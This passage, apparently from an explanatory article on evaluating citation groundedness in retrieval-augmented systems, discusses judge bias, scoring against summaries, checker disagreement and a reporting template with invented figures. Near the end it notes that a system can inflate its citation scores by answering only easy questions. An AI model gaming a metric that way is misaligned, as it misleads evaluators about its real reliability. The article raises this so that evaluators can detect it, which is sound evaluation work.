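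Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped somewhat. Asking it to reason step by step increased its drop on the science questions with random references from 48.7 to 66.2 points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any condition, so the problem is much smaller in some stronger judges, but model size alone did not predict which ones.

In answer-substitution tests, the right answer is deliberately false, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge would mark down the models that followed the edited passage. Comparing the answers as strings avoids this, as does using invented names. Consistent with that, Lee, Hwang and colleagues found smaller drops when the substitute was an obscure person than when it was a famous one. They didn't test whether judges make the opposite mistake, accepting a citation because the claim matches their own knowledge, but an evaluator should check for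 it.

### Scoring against a summary

Some systems shorten the retrieved documents before the model reads them, so evaluators must choose which version to score against. Mody had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 944 questions from summaries about 8% as long as the originals. Citation precision was 0.86 when scored against the summaries and 0.12 when scored against the original sentences.

In one case, the model wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary that contained that number. The citation got full credit, although another program had written the summary without linking to a source. The score would have been the same if that program had invented the number.

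The 0.12 needs careful interpretation because the summaries didn't record which sentences they came from, so a program had to infer them. For each part of a summary, the program took the ten source sentences most similar in wording, and an entailment model kept those that entailed that part. The same model then scored the citations, so one error could affect both steps. The search could miss a paraphrase, and it couldn't recover a fact that the summary had combined from two sentences. It found at least one source for only about 41% of the summary parts.

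The full documents also scored just 0.51, which is a fairer baseline than 1. A second entailment model gave 0.78 and 0.13 on 100 of the questions, so the gap doesn't depend on one scorer. No one has compared either scorer with human judgements. The result is good evidence that scores against summaries can be far too high, but it doesn't show that 88% of the citations lacked support in the originals. Mody also notes that none of these scores measure whether the model relied on what it cited.

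### What to report

A groundedness score is hard to interpret unless you know which checker produced it. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same set of answers, and the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations, since the strictest accepted only 25% of the supported pairs in a human-labelled set. In a comparison of three of the checkers, 60 to 80% of the citations flagged by one were accepted by another.

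Agreement between model judges can't replace human labels. In Ding and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). An evaluator should therefore label a sample of the system's own citations by hand, and Goo and colleagues suggest about 200.

The following template covers what a reader needs to interpret a score. The figures are invented.

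| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Property measured | Whether the cited passage supports the answer. We did not test whether it caused the answer. |
| Text used for scoring | Original passages, in full |
| Scorer | Named model, version and cut-off; caught 70% of unsupported citations in a hand-labelled sample of 200 and wrongly flagged 8% of supported ones |
| Overlap groups | Score for each quarter of the items, beside the score of a word-counting program |
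| Near-miss pairs | 58 of 100 pairs fully correct; misled by 36 of the 100 near misses |
| Abstentions | 6% when the document answers the question, 64% when it does not |

The overlap groups show whether performance falls when the shared words are missing, while the near-miss pairs show whether shared words can mislead the system.

The abstention rates belong in the table because a system can improve its citation scores by answering only easy questions. As in a near-miss test, the figures for answerable and unanswerable questions should be separate. If a system uses its own estimate of groundedness to decide when to withhold an answer, that estimate should be scored too. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines versions of precision and recall for this purpose and reports that improving them also improved the applications that relied on the estimate.
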